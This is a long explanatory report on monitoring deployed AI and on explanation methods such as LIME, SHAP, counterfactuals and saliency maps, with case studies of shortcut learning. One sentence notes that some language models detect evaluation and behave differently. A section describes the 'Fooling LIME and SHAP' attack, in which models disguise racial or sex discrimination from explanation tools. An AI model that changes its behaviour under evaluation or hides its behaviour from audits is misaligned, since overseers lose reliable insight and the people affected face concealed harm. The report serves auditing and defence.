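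The researchers compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. On the same measure that the lender used, the model ranked 63% of pairs correctly, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The model triggered alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A warning could have made the most difference for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but the model picked out just 183 of them.

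Epic and the Michigan researchers tested the model differently, so the gap between their figures isn't evidence of drift. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when a clinician intervened, so the model partly learned to predict what clinicians already knew. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official one and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told IHPI that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients. Hospitals could have caught this validation failure before they switched the model on. Results elsewhere ranged from 47% (slightly worse than guessing) to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

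Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The second version ranked between 82% and 92% of pairs correctly and beat the first version at every site.

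However, hospitals needed different alert thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. To catch 60%, Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had copied Emory's threshold. False alarms also remained common, since between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these thresholds didn't have sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

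Doctors' reactions could have distorted these results too, but in the model's favour. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, the alert helps create the record that makes it look correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch to the new version, which is somewhat reassuring. But all four sites had already received alerts from the old version, so this comparison couldn't detect an effect that both versions shared.

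### Explanations as monitors

A model's overall error can stay the same while one of its inputs starts making its estimates worse. Suppose the credit model's average error would be 10 units if it ignored every input. Last year the debts input reduced this error by 3 and the address input reduced it by 2, leaving 5. This year the debts input reduces it by 6 but the address input increases it by 1, which also leaves 5. A lender that checked only the total would miss the change in the address input.

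In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the preprint of a paper published in 2020, Scott Lundberg and colleagues found a way to get these separate figures. Feature attribution, which the next section explains, normally divides a prediction into contributions from each input. They divided the model's error this way instead, and plotted each input's contribution over time.

They tried this on a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, using records of about 147,000 procedures from 2012 to 2016. They trained the model on the first year and treated the next three years as if the model were in use. Two-thirds of the way through the records, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap wasn't visible in the total error, but the plot for room 6 changed sharply when it happened.

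The plots also led them to two problems they hadn't known about. The error from the general anaesthesia input spiked soon after the simulated release, which they traced to a temporary fault in how the hospital had configured its electronic records. The input for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, improved the predictions at first but gradually came to make them worse. New technology and staffing changes had altered how long one treatment for the disorder took. It was useful to tell the two problems apart because the first called for a repair to the data and the second for a new model.

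This is good evidence that explanations can reveal faults that a total hides, although it comes from one retrospective simulation. The method also needs true outcomes, which a hospital has as soon as the patient leaves the operating room but the lender doesn't have for a year. The hospital model had 2,185 inputs, so an alarm with a 5% false-positive rate per input would go off for about 109 of them by chance. A plot can also point to an input without showing what happened to it, so people at the hospital still had to discover the configuration fault and the staffing changes.

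The lender could detect a change sooner by tracking the attributions for its estimates, because it can calculate them without waiting for outcomes. If the address input added 1 percentage point to the average estimate in January and 4 points in June, the model is behaving differently. Like the PSI, though, the attributions can't show whether the new behaviour is correct.

### What practitioners still lack

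PSI and error plots cover only part of what an organisation might need to monitor. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still functions as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. Problems with how people interact with AI made up a larger share of the comments at NIST's workshops than of the excerpts from published research, which suggests that researchers may be neglecting them. The workshops weren't a representative survey, so they are better evidence of what worried the participants than of how common each problem is.

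Participants said that they lacked agreed standards for monitoring, and didn't always know what to measure or what to do when they found an anomaly. Companies that develop a model often can't see how customers use it, and customers can't inspect the model itself. Sharing logs would help, but logs may contain personal data. Some language models can also detect when people are evaluating them, and may behave differently as a result.

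One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" For most organisations it probably shouldn't, because the right interval depends on how quickly harm could build up and how quickly evidence arrives. The lender can check its refusal rate weekly and missed payments monthly, but it has to wait a year for a full count of defaults. It should also rerun its tests whenever the provider changes the model, even if none are due.

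NIST is also working on what organisations should do when something goes wrong, and held a workshop on managing incidents in May 2026. Its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses "super intelligence" where earlier NIST documents say AI. The bulletin lists future work that includes updating NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, improving how organisations collect evidence, and clarifying which duties fall on developers, deployers and users.

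## What does an explanation method compute, and what faults can it reveal?

Lundberg's team found the swapped operating rooms with feature attribution, which divides an output among the inputs. Other methods describe the same output differently and can lead an applicant to different remedies, even when none of them contains a mistake.

This is easy to check with a very small model. Suppose a second fictional lender makes riskier loans than the first and refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 35%. Its model has two inputs: whether the applicant has a low income, and whether they have a late payment on file.

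| | Late payment | No late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 45% | 37% |
| Higher income | 33% | 21% |

A warehouse worker with a low income and a late payment applies. The model puts his risk at 45%, so the lender refuses him.

### Models that people can read

This model consists of only four numbers, so explaining it requires no special software. A low income adds 12 points to the estimate for someone with a late payment and 16 points for someone without one.

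Bigger models can be readable too. In a decision tree, the reader follows one branch after another until reaching an answer. A generalised additive model works like a regression, except that each input gets a curve instead of a fixed weight:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(heart rate) + …

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) applied a model of this kind, with some extra charts for pairs of inputs, to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model predicts who will die, and its curve for age is flat until about 50, rises slowly until the mid-sixties and then climbs steeply until about 90. A doctor can compare this curve with what she knows about pneumonia, and can see exactly how much age added to a patient's score.

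A model's interpretability depends on its size as well as its type. The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* lists regressions and decision trees as broadly interpretable, but warns that a tree with thousands of features and relationships is much harder to follow.

### LIME

If a model is too complicated to read, an analyst can fit a simple model that approximates it near one case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a popular way to do this.

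LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting random words from a message or greying out patches of a photograph. It runs each copy through the original model and records the output. Then it fits a weighted sum to these outputs, choosing the weights that minimise:

Σ closeness of the copy × (original model's output − simple model's output)²

LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original case. It also limits how many inputs the simple model can use, so that people can read the model.

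For the warehouse worker, only four combinations of inputs exist. If all four get equal weight, the best simple model adds 14 points for a low income and 10 for a late payment. If the combination least like his (a higher income and no late payment) gets almost no weight, the figures fall to 12 and 8. No pair of figures fits all four cells of the table, so the answer depends partly on how quickly the analyst reduces the weight as combinations become less like the worker's.

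Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a model that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism. The model was right on 94% of messages it hadn't seen, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

The researchers then tested the model on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, and it got 57% right, barely better than guessing. They trained a second version after removing many of these clues. It scored lower on the original messages (89%) but higher on the web pages (69%). Anyone who chose between the two versions by their scores on the original messages would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

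### Shapley attributions

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows its arithmetic from game theory. Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's estimate and the average estimate in some reference population. The share of input *i* is:

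φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*. v(S) is the average estimate when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the reference population. If the inputs are set to the applicant's values one at a time, the formula gives the change in the average estimate when *i* is set, averaged over every possible order.

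Suppose half the reference population has a low income and a tenth has a late payment, independently of each other. The average estimate is then 30%. It is 37.8% among people with a low income and 39% among people with a late payment. With two inputs there are only two orders to work through:

| Order | Low income | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 37.8 − 30 = 7.8 | 45 − 37.8 = 7.2 |
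| Late payment first | 45 − 39 = 6.0 | 39 − 30 = 9.0 |
| Average | 6.9 | 8.1 |

The shares add up to 15 points, the gap between the worker's 45% and the average of 30%. The late payment gets the larger share.

Real models have far more combinations. The pneumonia data have 46 inputs, which can form about 70 trillion sets. Software therefore usually estimates Shapley values from a sample or uses a shortcut that suits one type of model.

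Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up shares like this, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof does not establish which reference population to use.

It also leaves open how to treat correlated inputs. Suppose a model uses only income, but everyone with a low income has a late payment and nobody else does. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output over people who share the applicant's values for S. Knowing about the late payment then reveals the income, so the late payment gets half the credit even though the model ignores it. Many programs instead assume that inputs vary independently. They would give the late payment no credit, but they have to run the model on combinations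 that no real person has, such as a low income with no late payment.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. Our lender gave the freelance designer one when it told her that her estimate would have been 7% if her debts had been average. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these explanations as something a company could tell people without revealing how its model works.

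Training a model means holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the data. They look for an altered applicant x′ that minimises:

λ × (f(x′) − target)² + distance(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises distance from the real applicant x. The software raises λ until the estimate is close enough to the target.

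Which counterfactual is closest depends on how the analyst measures distance. Suppose the designer could get under the 10% limit by paying off $4,000 of debt or by earning $6,000 more a year. In dollars, paying off the debt is the smaller change. But Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ. If this is $2,000 for debts and $12,000 for incomes, the distances are 2 and 0.5, so the higher income becomes the closest counterfactual. Earning more may still be harder for her, since large differences in income between people don't mean that any one person can easily raise theirs.

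Wachter and colleagues show the same problem with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test score. For one student with an earlier grade average of 3.1 and a test score of 39, the network predicted a slightly above-average result. They looked for the closest inputs that would make the prediction exactly average. Ordinary squared distance gave a grade average of 1.5 and an almost unchanged test score, while the distance they recommend kept the grade average at 3.1 and lowered the test score to 34. For another student, squared distance gave an impossible grade average of −1.6.

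Several counterfactuals for Black students also changed their race to white, which is good evidence that the predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the model ignores race, because it gives only one way to change the outcome.

### One refusal, two questions

The counterfactual for the warehouse worker is a higher income, which would make his estimate 33% and lead the lender to approve him. Without the late payment, his estimate would be 37%, and the lender would still refuse him.

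But if the lender ranks its reasons by Shapley value, it will name the late payment as the main reason in its letter. The applicant might wait years for the late payment to drop off his record, then apply again and be refused again.

Now suppose half the reference population has late payments instead of a tenth, perhaps because the lender has switched to data from a recession. The average estimate rises to 34%, the share for income becomes 6.5 and the share for the late payment falls to 4.5. The ranking has reversed, although the model and the applicant are the same. The share for the late payment is smaller because having one no longer distinguishes the applicant much from the reference population.

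The lender could also compare him only with people it would have approved. In the original population, all of them have higher incomes and a tenth have late payments.

| Reference population | Average estimate | Share for low income | Share for late payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth have late payments | 30% | 6.9 points | 8.1 points |
| Half have late payments | 34% | 6.5 points | 4.5 points |
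| Approved applicants from the first population | 22.2% | 13.8 points | 9.0 points |

All three rows are correct. Shapley values explain why this person's estimate differs from the average in a particular population, so a report of them is incomplete unless it names the population. A counterfactual describes what would have led to a different decision, which depends on the lender's limit. If the lender raised its limit to 38%, either change alone would be enough, and if it lowered the limit to 30%, he would need both. His Shapley values would stay the same in either case.

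Both methods also describe only the model, so they don't show that the worker would be more likely to repay if he earned more.

### Faults that accuracy hid

A model can score well by using a clue that happens to accompany the right answer. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues. The chest X-ray models that could exploit clues about the hospital are an example. Audits that use explanations have repeatedly found hidden faults in highly accurate models, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).

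The pneumonia model had a dangerous fault of this sort. A project in the 1990s was meant to predict which patients were at high risk, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One of its methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues' additive model learned the same pattern from the data.

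Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home. More testing on the same records wouldn't have caught the problem, because the patients with asthma in the test data had received intensive care too.

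Knowledge of how hospitals treated these patients confirmed the fault. This evidence is weaker than an experiment, but it would be unethical to withhold care to find out how many patients would die. The team also had a more accurate neural network, but rejected it because nobody could tell what else it had learned. They never saw the asthma rule in the network itself, but inferred that the network must have learned the pattern because the simple rules had captured it.

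In the additive model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but hadn't confirmed it. They could remove the asthma term or redraw it by hand, though the data can't show what risk to assign to asthma instead.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built many models that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models in the same way as several earlier teams. The positive images came from an online collection and the negative ones from a single US hospital, so any difference between the two sources also distinguished sick patients from healthy ones. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

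To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, a form of feature attribution that highlights the parts of an image with the most influence on the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the edges of the image and the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. Like SHAP, their method needs a reference population. They tried a different reference population on several X-rays and got similar maps.

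They then checked the maps by editing the images. In one pair of X-rays, one positive and one negative, they swapped the markers. The model's odds that the healthy patient had COVID-19 rose about a millionfold, and its odds for the sick patient fell by a factor of about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This is strong evidence, independent of the maps, that the markers affected the model's predictions.

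The test at other hospitals had already shown that something was wrong, and the maps suggested what. But outside tests can miss shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts, such as patient positioning, also worked at the other hospitals, so part of the model's remaining performance there may not have come from signs of disease.

In a more recent case, an explanation revealed a fault before it caused a failure. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) studied a model that finds manufacturing defects by comparing each photograph with photographs of sound products. Attributions showed that the model relied mostly on the defects but also on very fine detail in the background. So the researchers switched to a better resizing method, which smooths such detail away. The share of defects that the model missed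 rose from 4% to 26%, even though the picture quality had improved.

Another 2025 case is harder to interpret. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Accuracy rose from 71% to 82% when they first used software to remove the skull from the images, a common step. Saliency maps highlighted the outline of the brain, which the software had created. As a check, the researchers turned the scans into black-and-white shapes with no grey tissue and trained new models on those. Accuracy stayed between 78% and 82%.

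This confirms that a model can do about as well without the texture of the brain tissue. It doesn't prove that the original model didn't use the texture, because the retrained models might work differently. The outline also isn't necessarily a false clue, since Alzheimer's shrinks the brain. A test on scans in which different software had drawn the outlines would help to separate the effects of the disease from those of the processing.

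Some faults can be found without any explanation method. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a study in which a model identified Alzheimer's patients with almost 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of voice recordings, so the recording conditions must have indicated the diagnosis. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* similarly used separate models to look for particular clues in COVID-19 X-rays. It found that sharpness and contrast distinguished positive from negative images in one public dataset, but not in three that medical professionals had assembled.

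These checks are easy to run, but someone has to think of them first. An explanation is most useful when nobody knows what to look for, though somebody still has to recognise that the highlighted clue is a bad one. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten trusted the model before seeing explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway, and snow is much easier to recognise as irrelevant than an unfamiliar pattern in a blood test.

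### Should high-stakes models be readable?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using readable models in high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain complicated ones. She reasons that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and the original would be unnecessary, so every explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when.

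This is a good argument against relying on a simple model that imitates a complicated one. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that LIME and SHAP don't guarantee fidelity. But an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "With a higher income, your estimate would have been 33%" is true of the second lender's model, although nobody could rebuild the model from it.

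Rudin thinks incomplete explanations can be useless too. She shows saliency maps of the same dog photograph for two labels, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps look almost identical, so they show which parts of the image the network uses but not why it would assign either label.

Rudin's claim that simple models are often no less accurate than complex ones applies particularly when the inputs are a table of meaningful facts. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but Rudin reports that a list of three rules that uses only age and past crimes is about as accurate. Having more entries also makes errors more likely. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

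The hospital data mostly support her view. Caruana and colleagues' additive model ranked 85.8% of pairs of pneumonia patients correctly, compared with 84.6% and 84.9% for two types of model that people can't easily read. On a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it did as well as the best of the hard-to-read models. But that version had more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues listed only the six that added most to the risk of each of three patients. These lists are exact, unlike LIME's, but the model as a whole is readable only in principle.

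Sometimes a readable model is less accurate. On one dataset in the 1990s project, the neural network ranked 86% of pairs correctly and a logistic regression only 77%. A hospital that chose the regression because it was readable would misjudge more patients. The ICO says that the most effective models for classifying images and recognising speech are likely to be opaque. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains with images, but argues that designers can make such models somewhat readable without losing accuracy. She says she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. However, the work she cites is in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the data often come in tables.

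Readable models can also mislead people who misunderstand what the input values mean. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate recorded as zero, which means it was normal or nobody measured it. Most also have a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage. The model assigns a lower risk to that zero, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy. Someone who reads the model's curve for this test correctly could still draw the wrong conclusion about a patient's kidneys.

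Here readability helped, because the heart-rate curve looked so odd that the researchers investigated it. But not every misleading input looks odd. Our first lender's managers had a readable result about house moves and still drew the wrong conclusion from it. Wachter and colleagues cite a study in which restricting a model mostly to inputs that people considered fair made it less accurate and its results slightly more racist, which only a comparison of outcomes across groups could show.

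Rudin's case for readable models is strong for a lender with five ordinary inputs. The lender should build the best readable model it can and switch to an opaque one only if that does clearly better on the applicants it will be used for. A hospital that wants a model for X-rays may have no readable one that is good enough, and would then have to rely on tests at other hospitals and on explanations checked by editing the images.

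## How can an explanation be tested before anyone relies on it?

DeGrave's team checked its saliency maps by swapping markers between two real X-rays, which was enough to confirm one suspicious clue. A lender that plans to explain every refusal needs more systematic testing. NIST's MEASURE 2.9 recommends testing explanations but gives no procedure or pass mark. The lender has to find out whether the explanations describe the model, whether they stay the same when nothing important has changed, and whether the people who read them make better decisions.

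### Does the explanation describe the model?

A common test of an explanation's fidelity is to delete the input it ranks highest and see how much the output changes. If deleting a low-ranked input changes the output more, the ranking looks wrong.

A model usually can't run with an input missing, so an analyst who deletes one has to replace it with something. The second lender's model put the warehouse worker at 45%, and by Shapley value the late payment was the main reason (8.1 points, against 6.9 for low income). If the analyst replaces the late payment with a clean record, the estimate falls by 8 points, but replacing the low income with a higher one lowers it by 12, so the explanation fails because income has the larger effect. If the analyst instead averages over the original reference population, deleting the late payment lowers the estimate by 7.2 points and deleting the income lowers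 it by 6, so the explanation passes.

The replacement can also create an input unlike anything in the model's training data. If an analyst greys out part of a chest X-ray and the output changes a lot, the cause may be the grey rectangle itself rather than the loss of what it covers.

One way around this problem is Hooker and colleagues' Remove and Retrain method. The analyst deletes the top-ranked inputs from all the data and trains a new model on what is left, so the gaps are already present in the new model's training data. But Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often use explanations without having access to the underlying model. In those cases, they can't retrain it. The new model may also work differently from the original. If two inputs carry the same information and the analyst deletes the one the original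 relied on, the new model can use the other and perform just as well.

Analysts can avoid some of this by building a model whose workings they already know. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained more than one object, and trained one model to name the shape and another to name the digit. A good map of the digit model should highlight the digit and not the shape, and the maps highlighted the right object. This is encouraging, but a model simple enough for analysts to know how it works is also easier to explain than most models that people need explained.

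In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a much weaker requirement, that an explanation of a model should at least change when the model does. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, until no learned weights remained. At each step they made a new saliency map of the same image and measured how closely it resembled the original.

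"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tested networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a saliency map for a CT scan looks the same after the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed both tests, as did a method called GradCAM. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed, no matter how many of the network's weights the researchers randomised. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", so the problem is hard to spot by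 eye.

The technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some methods that failed this test had done well on other measures of quality. Passing doesn't prove much, because a saliency map could change whenever the model's weights change and still be wrong every time. A failure can also be disputed, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the results depend on the task, and that Guided BackProp passed when the pictures contained several objects.

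### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some explanations mislead even when the software has calculated them correctly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods with two properties. First, the shares assigned to the inputs add up to the difference between this output and the average output. Second, if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

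Suppose two credit models estimate the risk of default from the applicant's debts alone. Both estimate 13% for a woman who owes $20,000, and both average 8% over the reference population, so both attribute 5 points of her estimate to her debts. Paying off $2,000 would lower her estimate to 11% in one model but raise it to 15% in the other, which has an odd dip at $20,000. She can't tell from the 5 points which model was used.

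Bilodeau and colleagues proved that pairs like this exist for any applicant, any input and any size of share, provided the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks generally are. If a rule for reading the shares has at least an 80% chance of being right about every model in which paying off debt helps, then the rule has at most a 20% chance of being right about some model in which paying off debt hurts. Flipping a weighted coin, without looking at the shares, would be just as reliable.

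This result covers the worst case, and models trained in practice might behave better, so the researchers also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. With SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the predictions were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

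Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

The theorems don't rule out other methods. In a linear model, attributions do show how the output will change, and gradients show the effect of sufficiently small changes. Anyone who can run the model can also try a change and see the result. A single run shows what the model would output if one applicant paid off $2,000. Broader questions can take more runs. In one example, about 20,000 runs were enough to test whether a model was sensitive to any of ten pixels, catching over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms, provided the output couldn't change too abruptly.

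### Does the explanation stay the same?

LIME and much SHAP software rely on random samples, so two runs on the same applicant can rank the inputs differently. Using more samples usually fixes this. Krishna and colleagues used 3,000 altered copies per explanation when they ran LIME on tabular data. For the COMPAS data, which have seven inputs, they calculated the Shapley values from all 128 (2⁷) subsets of the inputs.

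Retraining can reverse an explanation's ranking of inputs, and more samples can't fix this. Suppose income and rent carry almost the same information. A model may rely mostly on income after one training run and mostly on rent after the next, with equal accuracy. The ranking must then either change between runs or be wrong about one of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly correlated. The lender can avoid the problem by giving up completeness and leaving the two inputs unranked.

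Explanations of the same prediction also vary with the method used. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP scores for whole regions had a correlation of 0.90, but scores for single pixels from two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001.

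In a separate study, the researchers showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the COMPAS model and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of their reasons were that one method had better theory behind it or was newer, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring fidelity.

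Intuition is a particularly bad guide here. It could have led an analyst to reject a correct explanation of the pneumonia model's asthma rule.

Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. The warehouse worker's Shapley values and his counterfactual identified different inputs, and both were correct. Agreement can also be weak evidence, because developers can bring it about through training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how to train a model so that explanation methods agree about it. Such a model may be easier to explain, but a buyer shouldn't treat the matching explanations as independent evidence.

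### A discriminatory model that looked harmless

A provider can also deliberately hide a model's bias from the tools used to explain it. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, the paper on NIST's reading list, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) took models that made decisions purely by race or sex and disguised them. LIME and SHAP create altered records that often look unlike any real record. The disguised models used a harmless input on those records but still discriminated on real ones.

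When discriminatory models were disguised using one harmless input as a decoy, LIME no longer ranked race as the most important input for any case in two crime datasets. In a German credit dataset, it no longer ranked sex first for 91% of cases. Hiding the discrimination from SHAP was harder. The disguise displaced race or sex from first place in 84% to 100% of cases, but the disguised models then made different decisions from the original discriminatory models 9% to 25% of the time.

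The attack exploits the same weakness that spoils deletion tests, so an obvious defence is to probe models with more realistic records. Slack and colleagues' results support this, because both LIME and SHAP exposed the use of race when the disguised model was bad at recognising altered records. Changing LIME's settings didn't help. Using both methods may help a little, since a model built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against these attacks, using Slack and colleagues' COMPAS results as a reference point, but a method that withstands known attacks may still fail against new ones.

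The lender can run a simpler check that doesn't rely on an explanation by counting the model's refusals in each racial group. A disguised model that decides by race still discriminates against real applicants, so the counts would expose it.

### Does it help the person who reads it?

Even an explanation with perfect fidelity can make people worse at catching errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a regression model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom.

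People who saw the weights of a two-input model that priced apartments were the best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-input model with hidden weights, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate. When the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, people who could see the weights corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't, and a second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

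The cause seems to be information overload. Adding a note that the apartment was unusual almost eliminated the difference. In another experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than before. A lender could copy both ideas cheaply.

Other experiments had found that explanations help, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that those experiments typically used an AI far more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time and the AI did so 87% of the time. Anything that persuades people to agree with such an AI will raise their accuracy. So Bansal and colleagues ran studies with 1,626 users in which the AI was about as accurate as the people. The users judged whether beer and book reviews were positive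 and answered questions from a law school admission test.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw an explanation of the answer reached 88%, which wasn't a significant difference. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them. They generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right.

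An average can hide this. Suppose an explanation makes people accept right answers 3 percentage points more often and wrong answers 15 points more often. If the AI is right 84% of the time, their accuracy on yes-or-no questions changes by (0.84 × 3) − (0.16 × 15), or about 0.1 points. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same explanation raises accuracy by 2.1 points and looks like a success. A user study should therefore report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

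*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles. People did better with explained AI advice than with no help, but the explanations added little to the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

Explanations written by language models haven't clearly changed this. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), they didn't improve average accuracy, and people relied more on both right and wrong predictions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 33.67% of the time when the AI was wrong, both before and after they saw an explanation. But *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised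 appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, with no measurable drop in how often people overrode wrong advice.

The results may be mixed partly because an explanation can only help if it contains something the reader doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that explanations reliably helped people detect fake hotel reviews, but offered little new information to people judging whether a beer review was positive, which most people can already tell.

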